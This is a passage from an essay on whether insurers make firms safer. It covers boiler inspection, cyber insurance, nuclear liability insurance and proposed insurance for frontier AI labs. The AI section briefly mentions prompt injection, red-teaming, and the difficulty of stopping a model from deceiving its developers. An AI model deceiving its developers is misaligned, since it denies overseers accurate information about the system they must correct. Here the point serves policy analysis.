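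Two members of Parliament attacked this reasoning in the late 1870s, in a debate recorded in Hansard as *Boiler Explosions Resolution*. Joseph Cowen said that opponents had made the same prediction about ships, mines and factories, and that inspection had made all three safer without making their owners careless. Thomas Burt, a miners' leader, said he could scarcely regard the argument as honest when manufacturers used it. He called the suggestion that each steam user should choose his own inspector "little better than a farce".

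The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 followed the committee's approach rather than Burt's, although Burt helped promote it. Its sponsor, Hugh Mason, was president of the Manchester association. The Act required owners to report explosions to the Board of Trade, which could hold an inquiry, but it did not require boiler inspections. Trade unions had wanted examinations for the men who tended boilers. They settled for inquiries partly because an 1880 law had made employers liable for injuries caused by carelessness, and an official inquiry could establish who had been careless.

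In the following years, union-backed bills for compulsory inspection, certification or insurance all failed, largely because the private inspection bodies opposed them. Bartrip thinks private inspection almost certainly delayed government action. American insurers ended up doing legally required inspections, while British insurers spent at least two decades helping to prevent a law requiring them.

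### Did boilers get safer?

The British record is the longer one. These annual averages come from the totals that Bartrip reprints:

| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840s | 10 | 21 | 2.0 |
| 1850s | 25 | 49 | 2.0 |
| 1860s | 48 | 71 | 1.5 |
| 1880–85 | 38 | 39 | 1.0 |

Boiler explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. The toll then fell to about 620 in the 1870s, and kept falling in the early 1880s even as the use of steam grew quickly. Some of the early increase is due to better records. The fall in deaths per explosion may also be due to better records, if people had begun to report small explosions that nobody would have noticed in 1845. Total deaths are a better guide because deaths are harder to overlook, and they suggest that British boilers became much safer after about 1870.

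The 1882 Act cannot have started this decline, which was already under way. The number of explosions did not fall after the Act either, with 36 in 1881 and 38 in 1885.

According to Hansard, James Bryce, the president of the Board of Trade, told Parliament in 1895 that about 1 in 2,000 boilers exploded each year, the same rate as in 1871. But he admitted that he did not know how many boilers there were, and assumed between 150,000 and 200,000. His rate implies 75 to 100 explosions a year. The Manchester association recorded 44 in a year at about that time, which would give a rate of roughly 1 in 4,000. Bryce and the association may have counted different things, since Parliament had widened the Act in 1890 to cover boilers in homes, ships and mines. Either way, Bryce's figure is too rough to show that boilers had not improved.

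American boilers were more dangerous than British ones. Hartford counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American. ASME puts the number of explosions that year at 159. There were 198 in 1887, and the engineering handbook *Steam* reported that the average over ten years had been about the same. ASME counts more than 2,000 explosions in its first decade and about 100,000 boilers in 1890, which gives a rate of about 1 in 500 a year, four times the British one. Fitch blamed the difference partly on the American spirit of "hustle". Compulsory inspection can't explain it, because Britain did not have it.

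These figures show no American improvement in the 1880s, when Hartford had been inspecting boilers for over a decade. They also end too early to show whether the code made boilers safer. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding", but does not give explosion rates from before and after 1915.

### Were insured boilers safer than the rest?

Burt gave Parliament the most direct comparison. In nine years, six of the boilers inspected by the National Boiler Insurance Company had exploded. He put this at 1 in 7,080 a year, against 1 in 2,000 for the whole country. (He also said the company had inspected 4,000 boilers on average, which would make the rate 1 in 6,000.) Five of the six explosions were so slight that the boiler did not move, and none of the six killed anyone. No boiler inspected by the Manchester association had killed anyone in 25 years, although at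 the national rate its 3,000 boilers would have suffered one or two explosions a year.

This gap is too large to be chance, but inspection may not have caused it. Witnesses told the parliamentary committee that the firms which paid for inspection already had careful managers and kept their boilers in good order. Insurers also turned bad boilers away. Burt himself mentioned a company that declined business because owners would not follow its recommendations. An insurer that did nothing but pick the best boilers would also have had a better record than the country as a whole.

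Burt also reported that the company's inspectors had pointed out defects before five of the six explosions. This would get around the problem if it showed that inspectors could tell which of their own customers' boilers were going to burst, and so were finding real dangers. But inspectors found fault with a great many boilers. Hartford's inspectors recorded nearly one defect for every boiler they examined in November 1889, so earlier warnings would be common even among boilers that never burst. Burt's best case is the one serious explosion of the six, where the inspector had strongly urged a repair and the owner had not made it.

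Later figures are less favourable to the Manchester association. In 1896 it reported that one of the 44 explosions it had recorded in the past year involved a member's boiler, according to Grace's Guide's *Manchester Steam Users Association*. That is roughly the number expected at the average rate if the association still looked after about 3,000 of Britain's 150,000 or more boilers.

Some insured boilers also failed badly. *Steam Boilers*, a newspaper article from the 1870s, describes one in Halifax that had been insured since 1871. Nobody had examined the inside for more than four years when it burst and killed six people, including one of the owners. The complaint about the lack of inspection came from the Manchester association, which competed with the insurers. In Rochester, New York, an insured boiler killed Hartford's own inspector less than five minutes after he entered the room to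 check the gauges and valves. A colleague's account, reprinted by Farm Collector, mentions no warning.

### What else could have made boilers safer?

Even if inspection was the only reason insured boilers burst less often, it reached too few boilers to explain the national decline. An insurance engineer estimated that independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 British boilers in 1870, under a fifth of the total. If they covered exactly a fifth, and these burst at Burt's rate of 1 in 7,080, the rest must have burst at about 1 in 1,700 to produce the average of 1 in 2,000. On these assumptions, inspection lowered the national rate by about 15%, while annual deaths fell by 45% between the 1860s and the early 1880s. Inspectors reached more boilers after 1870, so their contribution could have grown, but something else must have helped.

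Better materials and design are the obvious alternative explanations. From 1865 boilermakers began to replace wrought iron with mild steel, which is stronger. They also braced the flat ends of boilers more firmly, and in the 1870s they began to use drilling and machine riveting. Bartrip adds better medical care, better-educated workers and managers, and the employers' liability law of 1880, though that law came too late to explain the improvement in the 1870s. He doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Insurers influenced design somewhat through their advice and specifications, so inspection and design are not wholly separate explanations.

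American steamboats are a useful comparison because they had boilers and federal safety laws decades before Hartford sold its first policy. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) estimated the number of explosions on the western rivers per million miles travelled by passengers and crew. The rate fell from an average of 0.044 in the late 1820s to 0.008 in the five years to 1852. They found that the only safety law Congress passed in that time, in 1838, had no clear effect. A stricter law in 1852 did have a clear effect, and the rate averaged 0.002 over the next five years.

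Langlois and colleagues stress that steamboat boilers had been getting safer for a long time before 1852. One cause was the "doctor pump", which kept feeding water to the boilers when the boat docked. Earlier pumps ran off the main engine, so they stopped when the boat docked, and most explosions happened at or near docks. Langlois and colleagues also suggest that the government may have done more good by paying for research on boilers than by regulating them.

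However, their measure exaggerates the early progress, because travel grew much faster than the fleet. In the same data, explosions per ton of steamboat fell by about half between the late 1820s and the five years to 1852, and then by two-thirds in the five years after the law. The doctor pump and better water gauges were spreading at the same time, so the later decline can't all be credited to the law. Still, the steamboats are the best evidence here that compulsory rules made boilers safer, and insurers had no part in it.

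A few years before Fitch wrote, the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, made the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers subject to its approval. Most locomotives were uninsured, but Fitch also saw a "noticeable decrease" in their boiler explosions. He had only a year or two of results and gave no numbers.

Most likely, insurers' inspections prevented some explosions among the minority of owners who bought them, while better boilers did more to improve safety overall. Strict government rules probably also helped where they were imposed.

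### Why boilers suited inspection

Insurers had thousands of similar machines to learn from. Hartford's inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects in the ten years to 1915, so an inspector who came across a corroded plate could draw on the company's experience with many others.

Boiler losses were frequent and usually moderate. In the early 1880s, a boiler exploded in Britain about every ten days, killing one person on average. Insurers could cover these losses and could tell within a few years whether their inspectors were effective. Several boilers sometimes exploded together, as 36 did at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894, but an explosion in one town did not make boilers in other towns more likely to explode.

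A trained person could find most dangerous defects by looking, measuring or striking the boiler with a hammer. The lap-joint crack was an exception, but engineers could deal with it by changing the joint. Boilers also grew larger and pressures rose between 1855 and 1915, but the physics stayed the same, so what an inspector learned early in his career was still true at the end of it.

When inspectors were wrong, they often found out quickly. The Grover boiler exploded twelve weeks after it passed inspection, and the wreckage showed investigators which seam had given way. Massachusetts had new rules within about three years.

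British inspectors had no legal power to enforce their findings. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told the parliamentary committee in 1870 that his company could not condemn a boiler, only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of defective boilers that had stayed in use after his company stopped insuring them, sometimes with disastrous results. Many customers would not stop work long enough for an inspector to look inside the boiler, so the company had to either drop the policy or settle for examining the outside.

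## Does insurance make firms safer in other industries?

The boiler records cannot show whether insurance made owners safer, because careful owners bought it and insurers rejected bad boilers. Researchers have found better comparisons in other industries, where a change in the law altered who was insured and by whom, or where an insurer tracked what its customers did. Some of these studies found that insurance improved safety and others that it worsened it, and scholars have argued for more than a decade about which effect is typical.

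### Regulation or damage control?

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can often regulate safety better than governments. In their Cato Institute article, they argue that an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, whereas an official who sets a foolish standard does not pay for the accidents that follow. Insurers can also encourage a precaution without requiring it, as a building code would. Home insurers in Florida, for example, offer discounts for clips that hold the roof on in a hurricane, and owners can decide whether the clips are worth the price. They also point to workers' compensation, the insurance that American employers buy to pay injured workers. These insurers adjust each employer's premium to its past claims, and there is some direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

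The leading sceptics are Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, who argued against this view in 2022. Their main objection is that insurance makes people less careful, and most of what insurers do about safety only reverses part of that effect. In the laundry example, inspection only restored the incentive that insurance had removed, so the boiler was no safer than if the owner had been uninsured.

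Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that insurers gain much from making their customers safer. In Trout's summary, an insurer that pays to reduce a client's risk may lose the client to a rival that can charge less because it didn't pay for the work. Trout adds that insurers sometimes cut their own costs without doing much to reduce harm. For example, insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have concentrated on coaching them to avoid lawsuits, and insurers that cover company directors often do little to prevent corporate misconduct.

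Everyone in this debate agrees that insurance sometimes makes firms safer, but not always, so Trout tries to work out when it does with a two-step test.

### Is there anything for insurance to correct?

How much insurance can improve a firm's safety depends first on whether the firm was too careless before it bought insurance. If it was already taking the right amount of care, the insurer can at best restore that level of care.

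Suppose the owner of the laundry has only $20,000. Skipping maintenance raises the chance of a burst from 1% to 2%, but he can't lose more than $20,000, so maintenance is worth just $200 a year to him. It costs $1,000, so he skips it. Now suppose the law makes him buy insurance, and the insurer inspects the boiler and charges him an extra $1,900 if it is dirty. The extra premium and another $100 in expected deductibles bring the cost of skipping maintenance to $2,000, so he does the maintenance and the chance of a burst falls back to 1%. This time the boiler is safer than it would have been without insurance, so insurance has a net regulatory effect.

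The owner in this example is judgment-proof, but Trout lists other reasons why a firm might take too little care. Safety research costs money, and competitors can copy the results, so each firm does less of it than the industry needs. An insurer that covers several competitors gets more of the benefit than any one of them does. A firm may also expect the government to rescue it after a disaster. Managers often stay in a job for only a few years, and people tend either to exaggerate very small probabilities or to treat them as zero. A premium helps here because it turns the risk of a remote disaster into a cost in this year's budget.

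Trout expects insurance to help most with large accidents that hurt strangers. A company whose power tools injure its customers will lose sales, so it has an incentive to fix them even without insurance or lawsuits. A waste site has less of this incentive, because it may poison a neighbour's well without losing any customers.

Trout thinks frontier AI labs have many of these problems. They are racing each other for a huge market, their rivals can copy their safety research, and a disaster at one lab would damage the reputation of all. They are also young companies with little experience of rare disasters. But he expects insurers to provide a minimum level of safety at best, because they have no particular reason to correct the distortions that come from a race.

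### Will insurers do the work?

The second step is to ask whether insurers will put in enough effort to outweigh the moral hazard they create. Trout thinks this depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market.

Insurers examine large companies more closely than they examine consumers. A manufacturer keeps records of how it designs and tests its products, and its premium is large enough to pay for an engineer's visit. A household has few such records and pays a small premium.

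The size of the risk matters for similar reasons. People in the insurance business told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. An insurer entering a new market with small policies can wait and learn from the claims, but not when a single claim might ruin it. Insurers usually refuse to cover a new risk of that size. When governments have pushed them into covering such risks, insurers have put real effort into studying the risks beforehand.

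Other features of a risk make insurers less effective at improving safety. Many people exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s did not sue for injuries until decades later, when changing premiums could no longer affect how firms had handled it. When technology changes quickly, past claims are a poor guide to future losses. Criminals may respond to the insurance itself, since a kidnapper can hope for a larger ransom if the victim is insured. And when a firm is liable only if somebody proves it negligent, an insurer may save more money by spending on legal defense than on preventing accidents.

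The kind of insurer matters too. Most of the best-known successes involve mutuals. Even the sceptics accept that specialist insurers also do well. Trout's favourite example is nuclear power, where the insurer employs its own nuclear engineers.

Competition between insurers can reduce their efforts to prevent losses, for the reason Abraham and Schwarcz give. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in prevention. Hartford, a specialist that long had no American competitor, fits this pattern. But courts tend to judge negligence by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry, so a monopoly insurer could keep claims down by keeping the whole industry's standards low.

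By this test, the labs look like good customers because they are few and large, so an insurer could afford to study each one closely. But their risk looks difficult because the technology changes within months, criminals would cause some of the harm, and there are few past claims to learn from.

### Fuel tanks, oil wells and drivers

The best study of insurers' effect on safety is about petrol stations, whose underground fuel tanks can leak and contaminate water supplies. Many American states ran public funds that paid for the cleanup, usually without charging more for tanks that were likely to leak. When Michigan ended its fund, tank owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks.

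*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used 14 years of data on individual sites and found that the switch to private insurance reduced the frequency of tank leaks by more than 20%, preventing more than 3,000 leaks in eight years. The average cleanup cost $125,000, according to a summary published by the Cato Institute, so the state saved around $400 million. Leaks fell because private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace bad tanks before they leaked.

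This is strong evidence that insurers can get firms to replace dangerous equipment. But the study compares private insurance with a public fund that charges everyone the same, which Trout says is the arrangement that theory expects to produce the worst moral hazard. Private insurers did better than the fund, but the study does not show that they made owners more careful than they would have been with no insurance at all. A sceptic could argue that the whole 20% difference comes from private insurers limiting carelessness that insurance itself causes.

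There is some reason to think insurance would also have worked better than no insurance. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that a small firm can escape a fine for a leak by declaring bankruptcy, and that firms ignore rules about how to manage their tanks. An insurer collects its premium before anything leaks, so the owner can't avoid paying for the risk by going bankrupt.

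Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drillers is a more direct test of this idea. A small driller can take the profits from a well and then go bankrupt when cleanup is due. After Texas began requiring drillers to buy bonds, under which another company promises to pay if the driller doesn't, some small drillers left the business and environmental results improved. Trout cites the study as evidence that compulsory cover can make a judgment-proof industry safer. Some of the improvement probably came from driving out the worst firms rather than making the rest more careful, though the public benefits either way. The rule had this effect because many drillers were small, so it's less clear what a similar rule would do to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

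Two studies of car insurance seem to contradict each other. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied an American insurer that offered drivers a possible discount if they let it track their driving for a while. The drivers who accepted were already safer than average, and they became about 30% safer while they were tracked. The study therefore separates the effect of tracking from the drivers' existing safety, two explanations that the boiler records mixed together. But the result applies only to volunteers, and it provides little evidence about how they drove once the tracking stopped.

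Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states over a period when many of them made car insurance compulsory. They found that wider insurance led to more traffic deaths, because drivers took less care once somebody else would pay.

The difference is probably because Jin and Vasserman's insurer recorded how its customers drove, while an ordinary car insurer learns about bad driving only after a crash or a ticket. This fits Shavell's theory that compulsory cover tends to backfire when the insurer can't observe how careful its customers are.

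The evidence on pollution insurance is also mixed. Trout reports that insured firms sometimes did worse on small, frequent pollution and at best did slightly better. Insurance seems to have reduced the harm from large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from waste tanks. This supports his view that insurers try harder when a single claim could be very expensive.

Trout also gives insurers' inspectors and safety engineers much of the credit for a 50% fall in American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after states made employers clearly liable. As with the national boiler statistics, the fall is hard to attribute to insurers, because machinery and working practices were improving anyway and there is no group of uninsured workplaces for comparison.

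### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from computer break-ins, such as theft of customer data or ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. It is the sceptics' main example, and it resembles AI insurance more closely than tank or car insurance does, because in both fields the technology changes quickly and outsiders can't easily see how safe it is.

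The business grew out of lawsuits. In 2002 California passed the first American law that made companies report breaches of personal information. People who learned that a company had lost their data could now sue it, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal costs. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, one survey in 2015 found that a breached firm spent an average of $1.07 million on lawyers, compared with $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach. (Schwarcz is the same law professor who wrote the 2022 critique with Abraham, and Wolff studies cybersecurity policy.)

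The American government hoped that cyber insurance would make companies more secure. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security met with experts in Washington to discuss how to help the market grow. The experts expected insurers to learn from their claims which security measures worked, and then to offer discounts to companies that used them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. Insurers also rewrite their policies every year, so they would keep up with hackers better than a regulator could.

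The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the rest of the plan failed. They say insurers help clients cover the costs of attacks and avoid liability for them, but do little to make clients' computers more secure.

One reason is that insurers check their clients mainly through long questionnaires, whereas boiler inspectors examined the boilers themselves. The questionnaires ask whether a company encrypts its data, updates its software and uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone). A company can truthfully answer yes to all of these and still be easy to break into if it encrypted the data badly or forgot to turn on the second check for some old accounts.

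Insurers could test their clients' computers themselves, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that brokers and clients press insurers to keep the checks quick and unobtrusive. An insurer that insists on a thorough examination may lose the client to a less demanding competitor.

Insurers can't tell which clients are secure, so most set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that spends heavily on security then pays about the same as a careless company of the same size and industry, so its premium gives it no reason to spend the money.

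Insurers also lack good evidence about which security measures work. Companies did not have to report most kinds of attack, so they often kept quiet, and hackers changed their methods as defences improved. Insurers did not foresee the rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, which was so sharp that they doubled or tripled premiums for many clients.

Cyber insurers have learned less from their own claims than they should have. After a breach, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Anything the investigators write down might help somebody sue the client, so the lawyer sometimes prefers that they not record or share which safeguards were in place. Trout accepts that this happens, and says that some lawyers even stop investigators from telling the client what they found. The client then can't fix the fault, and the insurer can't warn its other customers. Hartford,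 by contrast, published a monthly list of the defects its inspectors found. But it mainly paid for damage to its customers' own property, so it had less to fear from a written record of what had gone wrong.

CSIS similarly says that cyber insurers never built the means to verify what their clients told them. It estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

### What profitable insurance does and doesn't show

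Trout has a more favourable view of cyber insurance. Insurers have recently begun to scan their clients' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. They also agree on a few measures that clients must have, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. This progress counters the claim that insurers can't find any safeguard worth requiring, but it is weaker evidence that the requirements have prevented attacks, because a client can implement the measures poorly.

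Trout also points to the industry's loss ratios, which are the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers typically aim for between 40% and 60%. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but the loss ratio for American cyber insurance that year was only 32.4%, lower than in earlier years. Premiums stayed stable until 2019, and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 did not raise them much either. Trout concludes that insurers as a group have priced major incidents fairly well.

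The figure for 2017 is less impressive than it looks. Trout himself says a ratio below 40% suggests insurers are charging too much. Many of the NotPetya losses also fell outside cyber insurance. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. As Trout acknowledges, cyber insurers also keep their claims down with exclusions and low limits, so part of their success comes from not covering the worst events.

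Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and notes that the ratios later returned to normal. But the pandemic can't be the whole explanation if ransomware claims were already surging in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say.

Even perfect pricing would not show that clients had become safer. Suppose an insurer charges each client $100 and pays out an average of $40, for a loss ratio of 40%. If attacks become twice as common, the insurer will pay out $80 per client. Doubling the premium to $200 prices the new risk correctly and keeps the loss ratio at 40%. Trout agrees that a good overall loss ratio is weak evidence that insurers can tell a secure client from an insecure one, which they would need to do to reward good security.

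A large insurance market doesn't show that insurance makes firms safer, because insurers can sell a great deal of cover to clients who are no more careful than before. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that AI liability will prove insurable, just as cyber risk became a $16.6 billion insurance business in the United States. Abraham can believe this and still doubt that insurance makes firms safer.

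### From cyber to AI

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, with insurers setting premiums by a company's size and industry, and AI companies learning that spending on safety does not lower them. Most of the problems that cyber insurers faced look worse for AI. Companies have strong reasons to hide harm done by their AI systems, and sometimes nobody can tell that AI was involved. If a criminal uses a model to write the software for an attack, the victim and its insurer may never find out. Few insurers employ people who can judge whether an AI system is safe, and experts disagree about which safeguards work.

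They make an exception for risks such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and frequent enough for insurers to learn from. For generative AI and for agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf), they want governments to require reports, audits and tests from the start. They concede that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers. But a regulator can at least force companies to report what went wrong. Congress didn't pass such a law for attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, partly because officials had hoped that insurers would collect the data.

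Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and so has a commercial interest in the answer, agrees that pricing each lab's risk accurately will be very hard, but argues that insurers can influence clients in other ways. They can refuse to cover any company that lacks a particular safeguard. To do this, they need to know that the safeguard helps, but not exactly how much. He suggests, for example, requiring protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

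The history of boilers supports him on this point, since Hartford relied more on refusing cover than on adjusting premiums. But Hartford knew what a bad boiler looked like. An AI insurer could write sensible conditions about passwords, access to the model's files and known kinds of attack, because security engineers already understand these fairly well. It would have much more trouble writing conditions that stop a model from deceiving its developers or reliably keep a new model from helping to make a biological weapon. Trout hopes that insurers will learn by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. This is much cheaper for an AI model than for a nuclear plant, but it reveals only the faults the testers manage to provoke.

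Competition can also weaken the conditions insurers set. A lab doesn't need to meet a strict checklist if it can find another insurer with an easier one or manage without insurance. In cyber insurance, this kind of shopping around created the pressure for light checks.

Trout also argues that even crude premiums can do some good. A premium based on a company's size rises as it sells more, so it works like a tax on risky activity. It won't make a lab more careful with each model, but it may discourage the lab from releasing models as quickly or as widely. The logic is sound, but the premium would have to be far larger than the ones insurers described to Trout. They said they might cover up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. For a $300 million policy, that would be $18 million to $30 million a year, which is unlikely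 to slow down a lab that raises billions. This is one reason Trout wants the law to require much more cover.

A premium based on sales also wouldn't reflect the danger from a lab's unreleased models, since it isn't selling them. A small, reckless lab would pay less than a large, careful one.

Trout offers no way for the insurance industry itself to stop lawyers from burying evidence, and thinks the only real remedy is to change the law. He argues that governments should require AI companies to disclose more, and should make developers liable for certain catastrophes even without proof of negligence. Insurers would then gain less from hiding how an accident happened and more from preventing the next one.

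## How do insurers oversee nuclear power plants?

American nuclear power already has the kind of liability that Trout wants for AI. After a severe radioactive release, victims do not have to prove that the operator was negligent, and the operator must carry insurance to pay them. Nuclear power is also the closest precedent for insuring very rare, very large losses. American nuclear insurers cover fewer than sixty power plants and have seen one serious reactor accident since 1957, whereas British boiler insurers in the 1880s could learn from an explosion every ten days.

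Insurers were wary at first. Trout notes that utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable cover, which they could not get. In 1956 a group of insurers formed a pool that offered $60 million of cover, when no other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million. Even so, this was far less than a bad accident might cost. The figures for cover come from *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The insurers supplied much of the report's account of insurance.

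### Who pays after an accident

Congress filled the gap in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The government promised up to $500 million on top of the insurers' $60 million, and the Act capped liability for an accident at the total, $560 million. Congress has since replaced the government's share with money from the operators of large reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current amounts.

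The first layer is private insurance. Each site must carry $500 million of liability cover, the most that insurers will sell. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, whichever plant had the accident. Each owes up to $158 million per reactor, which a 5% surcharge could raise to $165.9 million. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the total available is about $16.3 billion, including the first $500 million. Operators pay their share of the excess only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

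Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage to the public. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and operators share the remaining $4.5 billion at about $47 million per reactor. The operator that had the accident pays the same rate as everyone else. This gives operators a strong reason to worry about each other's plants. Private insurers carry only about 3% of the $16.3 billion, so they have much less at stake than the operators as a group.

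The industry owes nothing for damage above $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Critics call this cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims an assured source of money, which they might not get by suing a bankrupt utility. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. It calculates that the American limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

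### One policy for everyone involved

Many companies design, supply and repair a reactor, and any of them might cause an accident, but the Price-Anderson system makes the operator financially responsible. The operator's policy covers anyone who contributed to the accident except the federal government, so if a supplier's faulty valve causes a release, victims can collect from the operator's insurance. After a severe release, the operator and its insurers also give up most of their legal defences, so victims need to show only that the release caused their injury. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

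Insurers like channelling because they can offer only a limited amount of cover. If every supplier bought its own policy, one insurer might have to pay under several policies for the same accident, so it would offer less on each. Channelling also makes inspection simpler, since the insurer can concentrate on the one firm that controls the plant. But it gives suppliers less reason to be careful, so the operator has to check their work.

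### The insurers' engineers

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sells all the liability policies. It is a joint underwriting association, a pool of insurers that together cover a risk none wants to cover alone. It had 23 member companies in 2019, each of which took an agreed share of the premiums and losses.

The association American Nuclear Insurers says in *Engineering for Safety* that its engineers inspect plants, recommend ways to make accidents less likely and less harmful, and collect information for setting premiums. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) reports that they were already inspecting plants regularly. That paper focused more on claims over workers' radiation exposure during normal operation than on meltdowns.

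Everyday claims like these have cost the insurers more than accidents have. Arceneaux and colleagues report that ANI paid out about $522 million between 1957 and 2018, only $71 million of it for the Three Mile Island accident. Investigating and defending claims cost nearly two and a half times as much as paying them. ANI therefore has plenty of experience with lawsuits over low doses of radiation, but very little with the disasters the Act was written for.

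ANI's underwriters consider a reactor's type, size, location, containment building and operating history when they set a premium. Size and location usually make the most difference, and an operator cannot do much about either once the plant is built. But ANI also uses its inspections to give each site an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium.

Some evidence suggests that this factor tracks plant safety. Trout cites John Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), for data showing that the factor correlates with NRC reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023) also found a relationship between premiums and key measures of nuclear safety. ANI can apparently tell a well-run plant from a badly run one,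 which cyber insurers have struggled to do with their clients.

However, some of the correlation may come from ANI using the regulator's findings, because its underwriters take a plant's regulatory record into account and its engineers keep in touch with the other inspectors. The correlation also doesn't show that surcharges made anyone more careful. A 50% surcharge on the average single-reactor premium would cost $550,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns that much in about 14 hours.

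Refunds weaken the incentive further. ANI puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve, holds it for ten years, and then returns whatever claims have not used. In 2018 it returned 92% of the reserve from 2008. The refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so a careful operator shares the benefit of its good record with other operators.

### Three Mile Island and after

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurers opened a claims office within a day of the governor advising people to evacuate, and advanced living expenses to families who had left. They later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. They eventually spent $71 million, including legal costs, which was about half of the $140 million of cover then available.

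The system compensated victims successfully, but the accident happened to an insured operator, so it is fair to doubt how much the insurers had prevented. Their efforts before 1979 were not enough to prevent it, though they may have prevented others. Nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without them.

The operator also probably had a reason to be careful already. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the liability insurers spent. If the risk of a loss that size did not make the operator careful enough, a higher liability premium probably would not have either. Operators had a greater need for a way to learn from each other's mistakes, and for someone to pressure the worst operators.

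Later in 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and spreads good practice. In 1980 they set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Trout (2024) reports in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that NEIL's members must belong to INPO.

This condition is powerful because of a rule the NRC made after the accident. Operators must carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilize and clean up their own sites, and NEIL is currently the only company that sells it. An operator that left INPO and its inspections would lose its NEIL cover and have trouble meeting the NRC's rule. The threat of losing cover puts far more pressure on an operator than a modest surcharge could.

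INPO also has influence over managers. When one utility ignored its warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, the threat of government action, and the knowledge that one accident could destroy public trust in every plant.

Operators also have money at stake in each other's plants. Besides the payments they would owe under Price-Anderson, NEIL's members may have to pay it up to ten times their annual premium if it runs short. NEIL has never demanded this, according to the insurance rating agency AM Best. Members without an investment-grade credit rating have to put up collateral. NEIL also employs nuclear engineers to prevent losses.

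Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, says that a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability premium, and complains that INPO tries to prevent any release of radiation without weighing the cost. This is the opposite of the usual worry that inspectors chosen by an industry will be too lenient. INPO also normally keeps its ratings private, so people who live near a plant can't use them to judge how safe it is.

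### What premiums imply about accidents

Trout's best evidence that insurers understood nuclear risk comes from their prices. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's 1975 Rasmussen Report had estimated once in 20,000, a rate fifty times lower. Trout says a 1992 NRC analysis showed that the insurers were closer to the truth.

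The 1981 study, by Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, was mainly about how to pay for dismantling old reactors. The basic idea behind reading an accident rate from a premium is simple:

implied accident rate = the part of the premium meant for accidents ÷ the payout per accident

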